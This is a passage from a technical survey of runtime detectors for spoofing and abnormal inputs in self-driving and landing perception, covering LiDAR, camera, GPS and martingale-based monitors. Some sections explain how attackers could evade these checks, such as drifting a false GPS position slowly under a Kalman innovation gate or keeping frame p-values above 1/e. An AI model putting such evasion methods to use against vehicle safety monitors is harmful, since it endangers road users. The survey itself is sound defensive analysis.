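3. Add the points of the new scan, keeping track of which are old and which are new.
4. Group the points into clusters, and discard every cluster that contains an old point.
5. Raise an alarm if the clusters that remain, made only of new points, add up to more than a threshold.

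The first step is the hardest. The usual method finds the movements that bring each point closest to some point in the next scan. If the next scan contains a fake car, the method can match real points to it, making the fake appear to come from something in the earlier scan. To prevent this, Cho and colleagues add a penalty when points in the same cluster move in different directions, since the surfaces of a real object move together.

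They compared ADoPT with the earlier detectors on nuScenes. The first column of figures is the share of normal scans that raised an alarm, and the others are the share of attacked scans detected:

| Detector | False alarms | Fake car | Fake cyclist | Fake pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLO | 47.2% | 48.0% | 49.4% | 48.0% |
| 3D-TC2 with PointPillars | 20.7% | 98.6% | 95.0% | 56.9% |
| 3D-TC2 with SECOND | 19.6% | 98.3% | 45.8% | 47.5% |
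| ADoPT | 4.5% | 97.2% | 98.3% | 95.2% |

CARLO did no better than chance, even though two of its designers worked on this comparison. Cho and colleagues attribute this to poorly fitting bounding boxes. The nuScenes LiDAR also has half as many beams as KITTI's, so real cars return fewer points and look more like fakes. A physics-based rule still has thresholds that depend on the sensor.

For fake cars made of at most 64 points, ADoPT detected 85.4% of attacks and flagged 9.3% of normal scans. But the team used different clustering settings for these sparse fakes than for the dense ones in the table. Because an attack could use either kind, a car would need one compromise setting or two checks running together.

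Even at the better false-alarm rate, 4.5% of scans, ADoPT would raise 27 false alarms a minute at 10 scans a second. It is also slow, taking 2.1 seconds per scan on the team's server. A car at 30 metres a second would cover 63 metres in that time. A coarser version takes 0.7 seconds and keeps about 87% of the accuracy. Both versions are better suited to investigating an incident afterwards than to deciding whether to brake.

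### Checking other sensors against the camera

*PhyScout*, by Xu, Deng and colleagues (2024), uses the camera's view to check position signals, motion sensors and reported obstacles. If the position signal shows that the car has shifted left, everything in the picture should have shifted right, but a false signal doesn't change the picture.

PhyScout first finds landmarks in each image, small patches such as corners and edges that are easy to recognise again. By comparing their positions in successive frames, it works out where they are in three dimensions. It then uses the reported motion to calculate where each landmark should appear in the new frame, looks for the best match nearby, and measures the gap. If a landmark is X metres to the right of the camera, Y metres below it and Z metres ahead, it should appear at pixel position

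u = f X/Z + p, v = f Y/Z + q,

where f is the focal length in pixels and (p, q) is the centre of the image. If the camera actually finds the landmark at (u′, v′), the reprojection error is

e = √((u′ − u)² + (v′ − v)²).

Suppose a camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels and an image centre at (960, 540). A corner of a road sign is 2 metres to the right, 1 metre above the camera and 20 metres ahead, so it appears at (1060, 490). The car drives 2 metres straight ahead, and the corner, now 18 metres ahead, appears at about (1071, 484). If an attacker has altered the position signal so that the car also seems to have moved half a metre to the left, the calculation puts the corner 2.5 metres to the right, at about (1099, 484), which is 28 pixels from where it actually appears.

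A single landmark can be mismatched or sit on a moving lorry, so PhyScout averages over many landmarks. It also weights each squared error by the measurement's expected precision, so the error values it reports are scores rather than pixel distances.

Xu and colleagues define five conflicts between the sensors' reports and the scene:

- Space tearing: the reported position jumps, but the landmarks hardly move.
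- Space shifting: the reported position slides away little by little, and the landmarks do not slide with it.
- Entity confusion: an obstacle appears or vanishes in the model's output, but nothing in the picture changes to match.
- Semantic confusion: an object's label changes while its landmarks stay the same.
- Flickering: an object or its label comes and goes from frame to frame.

In some of these cases a large error is a warning sign, and in others a small error is. When a car's box disappears, PhyScout predicts where the box should be and looks for the old landmarks there. If they are still in place, the car is still there and the detector raises an alarm.

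In tests that combined the CARLA simulator with Apollo, an open-source driving system, PhyScout detected every kind of attack in 55 to 75 milliseconds without a graphics card. Finding the landmarks took at least 90% of that time. Apollo needs about 208 milliseconds to turn a falsified obstacle into a steering or braking command, so the alarm can come in time to block the command. PhyScout used about 8% of the processor's capacity while the car was moving.

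The perfect detection rate is weaker evidence than it looks because the team used experiments with the same attacks to choose thresholds that would catch them all. In a real-world test, a small indoor vehicle drove towards printed stop signs at 1 metre a second. PhyScout caught all the altered signs and raised no false alarms on the normal ones. However, even 60 normal signs without a false alarm would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of 5%, and driving slowly indoors is very different from driving on a street.

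The adaptive attacks were designed to raise the error, which can cause a false alarm or mask a hidden obstacle. Small computer-generated patches placed at random in a recorded street scene had almost no effect, because the landmarks are spread across the whole picture. In one frame, the attacker had to shift over 62% of the landmarks. Neither attack was designed to falsify the car's position while keeping the error low.

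### The innovation test, and why slow drift gets past it

Navigation engineers have long made a similar comparison without a camera. Aircraft, ships and drones combine satellite positions with inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. A Kalman filter, the standard method for combining them, repeats two steps. It predicts the next position from the inertial readings, and then moves the prediction part of the way towards the satellite position. The gap between the two positions is called the innovation, ν. If S is the variance the filter expects the innovation to have, the test statistic is

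g = ν² / S.

With several coordinates, this becomes νᵀS⁻¹ν, where S is a matrix. PhyScout's weighted error has the same form. When nothing is wrong and the noise follows a bell curve, g follows the chi-squared distribution, so an engineer can look up the threshold for any false-alarm rate. For one coordinate and a rate of 1 in 1,000, the threshold is 10.8. If the innovation normally varies by about 2 metres (S = 4), the alarm sounds when it exceeds 6.6 metres in either direction. With one satellite position a second, a rate of 1 in 1,000 produces 3.6 false alarms an hour.

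Drone software often expresses the same test as a ratio. *Neutralization of IMU-Based GPS Spoofing Detection using external IMU sensor and feedback* (2025) gives it as

T = ν² / (S G²),

with an alarm when T exceeds 1. The "gate" G is the number of standard deviations to tolerate, about 3.3 in the example above. A low result does not mean the signal is genuine. As *Towards Resilient UAV* (2019) puts it, it only means there is not enough evidence to believe in an attack.

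A sudden jump of 60 metres gives a g of 900 and triggers the alarm at once. A slow drift can cover the same distance unnoticed, because the filter follows it. Suppose the filter closes a share K of the gap each time, and the false position moves by s metres between readings. After one reading, the gap that remains is (1 − K)ν, and the next false reading adds s. The gap stops growing when these balance:

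ν = (1 − K)ν + s, so ν = s / K.

If K is 0.1 and the false position drifts by 10 centimetres a second, the gap levels off at 1 metre, and g stays around 0.25 apart from noise. After ten minutes the vehicle's estimated position is almost 60 metres from its true position, and the test has not raised an alarm. A real filter is more complicated, since K changes and the filter may also correct its speed estimate, but the principle is the same. *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery* (2026) derives a general limit for drones, in which the size of the innovation depends on the largest estimation error and the largest disturbance the attacker adds.

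Accumulating small innovations over time is better than lowering the threshold, which would add false alarms, because noise averages out and drift does not. An earlier method of this kind, described in *Carrier-phase and IMU based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Ground Vehicles* (2022), needed 15 seconds to detect a drift of 5 metres a second, by which time the position was 75 metres off. Road vehicles can detect a false signal faster by using bumps in the road, which jolt the inertial sensor and the satellite antenna together. A distant attacker would struggle to copy those jolts into the false signal as they happen. Ships have no such bumps but have more time to detect drift, and *Cyber-resilience for marine navigation by information fusion and change detection* (2022) tests statistical change detection on a sideways drift of 20 metres a minute.

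PhyScout is less exposed to this problem because the false signal does not affect the camera. But its gradual attack was fairly abrupt, moving the position by 0.2 metres per frame. With the camera in the example above, that shifts a landmark 18 metres away by 11 pixels. A drift of 1 centimetre per frame would shift it by about half a pixel, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary matching errors. At 30 frames a second, the reported position would still move sideways by 1.8 metres in six seconds, enough to take a car out of its lane. Comparing frames further apart would make the drift easier to detect.

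### Ordinary events that look like violations

When a pedestrian stands in front of a van, the laser hits the van in the space where the pedestrian's shadow should be. Hau and colleagues found that this was the main cause of Shadow-Catcher's false alarms. They reduced the problem by counting only points within 20 centimetres of the ground, which also excludes branches and overhead signs. They consider the remaining errors fairly harmless because the car will still detect the van and stop for it, though this argument is weaker if the van then drives away.

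PhyScout handles occlusion (one object hiding another) more neatly. If a lorry passes in front of a parked car, the car's box and landmarks both disappear, so there is no conflict. PhyScout's rule for labels seems more fragile, because object-detection models often switch a distant vehicle's label between car and truck, and such a correction looks the same as an attack.

The stray points that rain adds to a scan are usually scattered. ADoPT ignores any cluster with fewer than 17 points in its dense setting, or 9 in its sparse one, so isolated drops should not matter much. Wet roads may be a bigger problem for Shadow-Catcher, because they can reflect the laser away from the sensor and leave gaps in the scan of the ground. Most of the fake objects it missed were in gaps like these. PhyScout needs visible landmarks, and Xu and colleagues exclude heavy fog and very dim light from its intended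 use.

The hardest case is a real object that appears suddenly. A cyclist entering at the edge of the scan is absent from earlier scans, just as a fake object would be, and neither 3D-TC2 nor ADoPT has a special rule for the edge. Both rely on earlier scans, which help if the cyclist was visible a moment ago and then passed behind something. Cho and colleagues chose 10 past scans partly for this reason, but their results were nearly the same with anything from 2 to 15, so the additional scans may not help much. A detector could ignore new objects at the edge and react only to those that first appear close ahead, where attackers want their fakes, but it would then also react to a real child who runs out from between parked cars.

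As with PercepGuard, an alarm should therefore not make the car ignore the object. You et al. recommend that the car still avoid a collision when the check may be wrong.

### Longer attacks and newer LiDAR units

The tests of 3D-TC2 and ADoPT inserted each fake into a single scan. Attackers can now sustain a fake for several seconds, and after the first second the earlier scans contain it too. Cho and colleagues suggest deleting the false points as soon as ADoPT finds them, so that they never enter its memory. This requires catching the fake in the first scan, because ADoPT counts a cluster as real if it contains even one old point. Deletion would also make some false alarms permanent, because a pedestrian whose points were wrongly deleted from each scan would look new in the next one.

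Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, simulated attacks lasting 3.2 seconds on recorded drives and tested nine modern object-detection models. Models that combine several scans, in some cases up to 32, accepted more fake objects than models that use one, so combining scans did not work as a consistency check against fakes. When the fake was a stationary car with 500 to 1,000 points, the attack succeeded 32% of the time against a model that uses one scan and 54% of the time against a model that uses eight. Models that use several scans did better when the attacker erased a real car, because they could partly fill in what was missing.

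These models rely far more on the newest scan than on older ones. In one that combines four scans, an attack meant to erase a car succeeded about 47% of the time when it affected only the newest scan, and about 15% of the time when it affected only the other three.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a memory that compares each scan with the expected layout of the scene before the model detects objects. It helped a little against attacks that erase cars, reducing their success from 87% to 82% at the widest setting, but it mostly worsened results against fake cars. They suspect the training data is the cause. Engineers commonly give models more examples by copying cars from one scan and pasting them into another, often without removing the points that the pasted car should hide, so the models learn to accept the same violation that CARLO checks for.

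LiDAR manufacturers have meanwhile made it harder to insert false points. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) measured attacks on nine LiDAR units, while earlier research had considered only the VLP-16. Earlier assumptions about what attackers could do did not hold for the other eight units, all newer. Some newer units fire at slightly random times, so an attacker cannot predict when a false pulse must arrive. Others give each pulse a "fingerprint", a pattern that the echo must match.

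Neither feature stops an attacker who floods the sensor with pulses. According to *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026), this leaves a point cloud close to random noise, in which no check on the points can separate real from false. The paper proposes going back to the full light signal that the sensor recorded before reducing it to points. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) describes a sensor chip that does the check itself, changing the fingerprint at random for every shot and accepting only matching echoes. The design assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works but cannot guess the next fingerprint. This is a clearer basis for security than a threshold on shadows, but it requires new hardware.

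Cars and robots with older units can still use other sources of evidence. In *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) compare scans from neighbouring vehicles, since an attacker can usually target only one vehicle at a time. Their method correctly identified each type of attack in simulation, but it needs other equipped vehicles nearby.

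Some robots also use LiDAR to work out their position by matching each scan to a map. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) presents an attack on this process and a detector, ISD-SLAM. The detector compares the scan-matching result with the motion measured by inertial sensors, much as the innovation test does for satellite signals. ISD-SLAM suppressed the sudden position errors that the attack caused, but the best settings are hard to find when the route is not known in advance.

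## Lane keeping: combining evidence from successive camera frames

A simple lane-keeping model takes in a camera image and returns a steering angle. It doesn't output bounding boxes or distances, so a detector has no object tracks or positions to check. It is also hard to tell whether a single steering angle is wrong, because many angles keep the car on the road and it leaves only after a series of poor ones. A detector can still score how unusual each image looks, but a raindrop or a road sign can raise the score for a moment without affecting the steering. Designers therefore combine scores from successive frames to raise alarms early with few false ones.

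### SelfOracle: smoothing the score

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco and Calzana, 2019) describes SelfOracle, a detector that uses an autoencoder trained on images from normal driving. For each new image, SelfOracle measures the average squared difference between the image's pixels and those of the autoencoder's reconstruction. It then averages this error over the last few frames and raises an alarm if the average is above a threshold.

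To set the threshold, they fitted a gamma distribution, a lopsided bell curve that covers only positive numbers, to the errors on normal images. If the distribution gives a share F(e) of normal images an error of at most e, and the engineer will accept a false-alarm rate r, the threshold is

θ = F⁻¹(1 − r).

In one case the fitted curve had a shape of 15 and a rate of 392, so the average error was 15/392, or 0.038. The curve gives a threshold of about 0.056 for a false-alarm rate of 5% and 0.065 for 1%. This method needs no examples of crashes.

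Stocco and Calzana tested SelfOracle with three steering models on three tracks in a driving simulator. In most of the 72 runs, darkness, rain, snow or fog came and went as the car drove. SelfOracle had to raise the alarm within a window of about three seconds that ended more than four seconds before the car left the road or hit something. These are the results for the autoencoder that caught the most failures at the 5% setting:

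| Chosen false-alarm rate | Failures predicted | False alarms, normal conditions | False alarms, changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| 1% | 56% | 0.2% | 5.2% |

The paper's introduction gives a false-alarm rate of 1% alongside the 77%, but the detailed results give 4.6%. These rates are per window, so 4.6% means roughly 55 false alarms an hour in good weather, and 0.2% means two or three. In changed conditions, only 28% of the alarms at the 5% setting came before a failure. Some of the others were reasonable warnings about fog or rain that the car drove through without a failure.

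The choice of threshold matters as much as the score. Another version of SelfOracle predicted each image from earlier ones and separated dangerous windows from safe ones almost as well (AUC 0.915 versus 0.924). But at the 5% setting it caught only 10% of failures, because its fitted threshold was much too high.

SelfOracle did only slightly worse when it had to warn of a failure 60 frames ahead (about six seconds, or 80 metres at the test speed of 30 miles an hour). Stocco and Calzana advise caution about this result because the simulated weather worsened smoothly and the images looked unusual long before anything went wrong. An alarm may have indicated little more than heavy rain. They also trained and tested on the same three tracks, so the results don't show how often an unfamiliar road in sunshine would cause a false alarm.

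Later monitors use more elaborate filters. *LSRE* (2025) uses hysteresis, which makes an alarm harder to switch on or off than a single threshold would. In 30 minutes of normal simulated driving, the filter cut the share of frames with a false alarm from 8.29% to 0.98%, or from about two and a half minutes to about 18 seconds. *EvoEye* (2026) trains a network to compute a collision-risk score from recent frames and the outputs of the car's perception, prediction and planning software. A learned filter can detect patterns that an average would blur, but it needs examples of driving that ends badly.

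Better filtering cannot help if the score has little to do with driving errors. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested monitors that use a driving model's internal activity, on one system that maps lanes and another that plans the car's path. Simpler monitors that used only information such as the vehicle's state and the model's outputs did better, and adding internal activity to them did not clearly improve them.

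### P-values and martingales

An average gives no indication of how surprising a run of high scores would be in normal driving. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, used conformal methods to measure this. They set aside a calibration set of normal images that the detector had not trained on and compared each new image with it:

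p = (calibration images that score at least as high as the new one) / (all calibration images).

One test used 2,040 calibration images. If only 20 of them score higher than a new image, the new image has a p-value of about 0.01. In normal driving, p should be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so a value of 0.01 or less should turn up about once in 100 frames, or every five seconds at 20 frames a second. A single small p-value is therefore weak evidence that the input is abnormal.

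A run of small p-values is much more informative. To measure it, the detector uses a martingale, a quantity that behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. It starts at 1, and each new p-value multiplies it by ε p^(ε−1), where ε is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how the gambler bets. After n frames it is

M = Π ε p_i^(ε−1), for i = 1 to n.

If ε is 0.5, each p-value multiplies M by 0.5/√p. A p-value of 0.25 leaves M unchanged, smaller ones raise it, and larger ones lower it. Suppose four ordinary frames come before four strange ones:

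| Frame | p-value | Multiplier | M so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 2.50 | 0.72 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 5.00 | 3.6 |
| 7 | 0.01 | 5.00 | 18 |
| 8 | 0.04 | 2.50 | 45 |

If only frame 6 had been strange, M would have risen to about 1.4 and then drifted down again. In normal driving the multiplier averages exactly 1, so by Ville's inequality the chance that M ever reaches a level C is at most 1/C. If the p-values are independent, an alarm set at M = 20 has at most a 5% chance of sounding falsely, however long the drive.

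The best ε depends on how small the p-values will be, which nobody knows in advance. Cai and Koutsoukos therefore average over all of them:

M = ∫₀¹ Π ε p_i^(ε−1) dε.

For the eight frames above, this gives about 19.

They tested the method on a simulated emergency braking system. A car travelling at 90 to 100 kilometres an hour approached a stationary one about 100 metres ahead, and a camera model estimated the distance. The model had been trained only on light rain. In one run with heavier rain, its estimate was wrong by almost 11 metres and the cars collided. The faster version of the detector scores each image by how far a network places it from the centre of the normal images, then calculates M over the last 5, 10 or 20 frames. With 20 frames and the stricter of two thresholds, it raised an alarm in all 92 runs with heavier rain than in training and in none of the 108 normal runs. The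 normal runs lasted about seven seconds each, so the false-alarm result covers only 13 minutes of driving.

This version takes about 2 milliseconds per frame. A second version uses an autoencoder to generate several variations of each frame, calculates M from those, and accumulates the results over time. It takes 19 to 75 milliseconds per frame, so at the slowest setting it cannot keep up with the camera's 20 frames a second.

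In another test, lines painted on the road misled a steering model. The detector flagged all 105 attacks, including the 36 that did not cause a crash. Cai and Koutsoukos did not test an adaptive attack. One possible attack exploits the formula for M, in which a p-value above 1/e (about 0.37) cannot raise M for any value of ε. An attacker can therefore avoid the alarm by making sure that every frame is stranger than at most 60% of normal frames. A slow drift gets past the innovation test through the same weakness.

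### Checking the order of the frames

A camera that gets stuck and keeps sending the same picture can defeat both detectors, since each copy looks like a normal road. Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues (2022), in *CODiT*, built a detector that tests whether the frames follow each other in a normal way:

1. Take a window of 16 frames and alter its timing at random: play it at double speed, reverse it, shuffle it, reverse only the second half, or leave it alone.
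2. Ask a network trained on normal driving to guess which change was made.
3. Turn the network's error into a p-value by comparing it with errors on calibration windows.
4. Repeat this, 20 times in most of the tests, and combine the p-values.

On normal footage, the network can usually classify whether a window of frames is in forward, reversed or shuffled order. If the camera is stuck, the window looks the same in any order, so the network can do no better than chance. A car skidding sideways can also cause errors, because the scene moves in a way the training footage did not contain.

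CODiT combines the p-values with Fisher's method. If t is the product of n p-values, the combined value is

t × Σ (−ln t)^i / i!, for i = 0 to n − 1.

Two p-values of 0.1 multiply to 0.01, but their combined p-value is 0.01 × (1 + 4.6), or 0.056. Two mildly unusual results are more suspicious together than either is alone, but much less suspicious than a single result with a p-value of 0.01.

In simulated driving, CODiT had an AUC of 0.997 for fog, 0.989 for darkness and 0.967 for snow. The autoencoder version of Cai and Koutsoukos's detector scored between 0.51 and 0.53 on all three, close to chance. Kaur and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, but the gap is large enough to show that good results in simulated rain don't carry over to all weather. On real footage of skidding cars, a version of CODiT that combined only five p-values had an AUC of 0.91.

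CODiT has a proven limit on false alarms for a single window. To keep the calibration windows independent, it uses only one from each recorded drive. The weather tests had 13 such drives, so no single p-value could fall below 1/14. The proof also treats the 20 p-values as independent, which is doubtful because they all come from the same 16 frames. Extending the guarantee to a whole drive would require a fresh calibration set for every window, which is too slow for a moving car. With one fixed set, Kaur and colleagues expect the average false-alarm rate to match or even exceed the chosen rate.

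### Voting, and why ten frames are not ten opinions

A simpler method is to judge each frame separately and take a vote. *Detection of Adversarial Physical Attacks in Time-Series Image Data* (Kaur, Kantaros and colleagues, 2023) does this for traffic signs with stickers that make a model misread them. Its single-frame detector, VisionGuard, brightens a copy of the image and raises an alarm if the model's class probabilities change too much. The voting version, VisionGuard*, raises an alarm if VisionGuard flags at least half of the recent frames.

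VisionGuard wrongly flagged 14.6% of the frames that showed a clean speed-limit sign. If its errors were independent, the chance of exactly k wrong votes among 10 frames would be

C(10, k) × 0.146^k × 0.854^(10−k),

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of 10. Adding this up for k = 5 to 10 gives 0.9%, so voting should have removed about 94% of the false alarms. It removed far fewer:

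| Frames voting | False alarms if errors were independent | False alarms measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| 10 | 0.9% | 12.6% |
| 30 | under 0.001% | 4.2% |
| All so far | – | 1.4% |

The videos explain why. Someone approached each sign from about 15 metres away over roughly 12 seconds, filming at 30 frames a second with a phone. The phone moved at most about 4 centimetres between frames, so ten successive frames were nearly the same picture, and whatever fooled the detector in one probably fooled it in the rest. If the errors in any two frames have a correlation of ρ, then n frames carry about as much information as

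n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.8, ten frames are worth 1.2.

The camera's view changes more between frames when the car is moving fast. At 30 metres a second, the car moves a metre from one frame to the next. But dirt on the lens, fog and low sun affect every frame at any speed. Spacing the votes further apart helps when successive views are too similar, but doesn't help much with dirt, fog or low sun.

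The same dependence between frames affects martingales. Suppose an ordinary but unusual view has a p-value of 0.01 and stays almost unchanged for four frames. With ε at 0.5, M grows by a factor of 5⁴, or 625. Under Ville's inequality, a rise from 1 to 625 has at most a 1 in 625 chance in normal driving, yet views this unusual make up 1 frame in 100. In one of Cai and Koutsoukos's normal runs, the autoencoder rebuilt a speed-limit sign poorly, and the p-values stayed low until the car had passed it. They acknowledge that successive frames are not independent and that, without a limited window, M would keep growing even in normal driving. They assume that frames within a short window differ mainly by random noise. The sign shows that this assumption can easily fail, so an engineer has to measure the false-alarm rate on long recordings instead of taking it from the formula.

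Voting also makes a bad detector worse. Kaur and colleagues tried it with a detector that was designed for faint digital noise and recognised only 34% of the frames with a stickered speed-limit sign. Voting over 30 frames lowered that figure to 27%, and voting over all the frames so far lowered it to 11%.

A persistence rule is stricter than a vote because it requires the score to stay high for a set number of consecutive frames. Li and Velipasalar (2020), in *Weighted Average Precision*, base that number on the car's tracker, which keeps an object for a while after the object-detection model loses it. They argue that the abnormal-input detector can ignore a disturbance that ends before the tracker drops the object, because it should do little harm.

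They chose three frames because the best attack on trackers at the time needed about that many. Their detector compares an object-detection model's boxes on the original image and on a copy with slightly coarser colours, giving large boxes more weight. Against one strong attack, requiring three frames raised accuracy from 72% to 85%. But elsewhere the paper gives about 84% for single frames with what appear to be the same settings, which would make the gain very small.

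The rule raises the alarm at about the moment the attack takes effect on the tracker, which leaves no spare time to respond. It also misses intermittent attacks, like the one that disrupted the driving system Transfuser. Requiring successive frames to agree lowers the detection rate too. If a detector catches 90% of bad frames and its misses are independent, it catches three in a row only 73% of the time.

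### What waiting costs in metres

Suppose SelfOracle averages 20 frames from a camera that delivers ten a second, and thick fog suddenly doubles the error from 0.038 to 0.076. The average takes about 10 frames, or one second, to pass the 5% threshold of 0.056, and a car at 30 metres a second travels 30 metres in that time. Averaging five frames would cut this to about 9 metres, but brief disturbances would cause more false alarms.

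Cai and Koutsoukos's braking tests give measured delays, counted from the moment the rain exceeded what the model had trained on. The last column converts them to metres at 95 kilometres an hour, ignoring any braking in the meantime:

| Frames in window | Threshold | False alarms in 108 normal runs | Average delay, frames | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Lower | 2 | 15.1 | 20 m |
| 5 | Higher | 1 | 20.9 | 28 m |
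| 10 | Lower | 1 | 14.4 | 19 m |
| 10 | Higher | 0 | 17.8 | 23 m |
| 20 | Lower | 1 | 12.0 | 16 m |
| 20 | Higher | 0 | 13.3 | 18 m |

For each window length, the higher threshold removed one false alarm and delayed detection by 2 to 8 metres. A difference of one false alarm in 108 runs could easily be luck. The longest window gave the fastest detection. A longer window multiplies more small p-values together, so M can reach a high threshold sooner. Part of the delay comes from the test design, because the rain increased gradually and had barely passed the limit when the count began.

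These distances matter because the car still has to brake. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, calculate the stopping distance in metres as

s r / 3.6 + s² / (250 f),

where s is the speed in kilometres an hour, r is the reaction time in seconds and f is the friction of the road. Braking from 95 kilometres an hour takes 48 metres on dry asphalt (f = 0.75), so a detection delay of 23 metres adds almost half as much again. On wet asphalt (f = 0.25), braking alone takes 144 metres. A car that waits to be sure about rain is therefore using up distance when it has least to spare.

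*Accident Anticipation via Temporal Occurrence Prediction* (2025) found that a stricter limit on false alarms hurt predictions made 1 to 1.5 seconds before a crash much more than those made in the last half second, because many of the early predictions were spurious. A car travelling at 30 metres a second is 30 to 45 metres from the crash at the time of the early predictions, and at most 15 metres away at the time of the later ones.

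Because dangerous frames are so rare, a threshold low enough for early warnings will produce mostly false alarms. Using two thresholds could reduce this trade-off, with a low one that makes the car ease off the accelerator and a higher one that makes it stop. None of the tests above included this, and SelfOracle's designers left the car's response to future work.

### Weather, altered signs and real cars

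A car can infer from a flickering output that something is wrong, but not what. Vassilev and colleagues, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, ran five object-detection models on simulated approaches to a stop sign at 30 miles an hour. They averaged the models' confidence that the sign was there. For a safe approach, the average had to reach 0.75 before the car came within 25.55 metres of the sign, the car's stopping distance on a dry road, and stay at least that high.

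In one run with no tampering, at night in the rain and with a parked ambulance hiding part of the sign, confidence rose to 0.68 at about 17 metres from the sign, fell to 0.55 at 14 metres, and then recovered. In another run, with fog, heavy rain, low sun and a tree in the way, confidence briefly passed 0.75 at about 20 metres and then fluctuated until the car was 8 metres away.

Confidence also jumped about when the researchers changed the sign's colour, contrast and texture. They tested this sign in clear weather and again with the sun directly ahead:

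| Distance to the sign | Clear weather | Sun glare |
|---|---|---|
| About 40 m | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Low point around 30 m | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 25.55 m | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 19.55 m | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| 16.55 m | 0.42 | 0.40 |

The two columns are so similar that the altered sign probably caused most of the instability in both, although Vassilev and colleagues present the second run as evidence of the effect of glare. The night-time run is better evidence that weather alone can contribute to flicker, but the ambulance makes it impossible to say how much. A monitor that detects fluctuating confidence cannot distinguish vandalism from rain. Slowing down is a sensible first response to both, but a car in fog may need to stay slow for miles, while one facing a damaged sign could check its map.

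Some of the worst failures involved no flicker. With the altered sign in thick fog and low sun, average confidence stayed around 0.02 from 44 metres down to the stopping distance. The output was consistent over time, so a temporal check would have passed it.

The team saw both patterns in a real car driven by a human, with a person partly blocking a stop sign. At 10 miles an hour, confidence passed 0.75 at about 28 metres, then dropped suddenly from 0.85 to 0.15 at 10 metres before recovering at 7 metres. At 25 miles an hour, it stayed near zero until the car was within its stopping distance of 19 metres, and passed 0.75 only at about 13 metres. A monitor could have flagged the sudden drop in the first run, but the second run showed nothing abnormal until it was too late to stop comfortably.

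These two runs tested perception models, not monitors. The evidence for SelfOracle, CODiT and the other detectors in this section comes from simulators, recorded footage and phone videos, and no road test of any of them in a full-size car seems to have been published. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) suggests that such a test could give quite different results. It compared a one-sixteenth-scale self-driving car with a simulated version and found that corrupted images caused more frequent and more severe failures on the real track than in the simulator, while adversarial attacks were less effective on the track.

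## Runway detection: telling harmless novelty from inputs the model gets wrong

Some of SelfOracle's alarms came in fog or rain that the steering model handled without trouble. Withholding good answers also does harm, much as the autoencoder meant to clean up attacked speech made normal speech harder to transcribe. Telling harmless novelty from dangerous novelty takes knowledge of the task. Landing an aircraft is a useful case because engineers can express much of that knowledge as numbers.

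In vision-based landing, a camera films the runway and software calculates the aircraft's position from where the runway appears in the picture. The software first draws a box around the runway. Dario and colleagues trained an object-detection model to do this and tested three kinds of detector on it.

### Three things to check

- A conditions check tests whether the aircraft is inside the operational design domain, meaning the conditions its designers specified, such as distance and weather. It usually applies simple rules to readings from other sensors.
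- A familiarity check looks for out-of-distribution images, which are unlike the training data.
- A model-scope check looks for inputs that this particular model gets wrong, whether or not they look familiar. Two models trained on the same images make different mistakes, so they have different scopes.

The three can disagree about the same image, as in these imagined cases:

| Scene | Within specified conditions? | Familiar image? | Model right? |
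|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day, aircraft farther out than the specified distance | No | Yes | Yes |
| Normal approach to a runway in red desert, with no desert in the training images | Yes | No | Yes |
| Normal approach over grass, but the model boxes a taxiway beside the runway | Yes | Yes | No |

A perfect conditions check would reject the good answer in the first scene, a perfect familiarity check would reject the good answer in the second, and both would accept the taxiway.

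Dario and colleagues classify a detector as a model-scope check if it uses the model's internal activity or output, even if its designers call it an out-of-distribution detector. An odd pattern of activity may come from a strange image or from the model misreading an ordinary one, and the pattern alone is not enough to tell which.

### The geometry of an approach

The specified conditions in the landing study start from six limits on the aircraft's position and attitude:

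| Quantity | Allowed range |
|---|---|
| Distance to the runway | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles (about 150 m to 5.6 km) |
| Downward angle of the path | 2.2° to 3.8° |
| Sideways angle of the path | Up to 4° either way |
| Roll | Up to 10° either way |
| Pitch | Level to 8° nose-down |
| Yaw | Up to 10° either way |

The first three limits describe a cone that narrows towards the runway. An aircraft at distance D with path angle a is at height D × tan a. Three nautical miles out, it must therefore be 213 to 369 metres up and within 389 metres of the centre line. At the near end, it must be 6 to 10 metres up and within about 10 metres of the centre line.

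The runway must also have distinctive markings and be fully visible, in clear daylight without fog or rain. It must be the only runway whose cone contains the aircraft, since otherwise either of two runways could be the right answer.

The same geometry limits where a runway can appear in the picture. If yaw is measured between the camera's direction and the runway's, a runway can be at most 4° + 10° = 14° to the side of the picture's centre when the wings are level. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, that is 1,000 × tan 14°, or 249 pixels. If the model draws a box farther out, either the box is wrong or the aircraft is outside its cone. Distance also matters because a runway 45 metres wide spans about 49 pixels from half a nautical mile away but only 8 from three nautical miles, which gives the model little detail to use.

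Dario and colleagues did not test a check on the box's position, which they would class as a model-scope method.

### Why unfamiliar does not mean wrong

Much research on detectors measures only how well they spot unfamiliar inputs. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that this is a poor proxy for how well detectors catch the model's errors.

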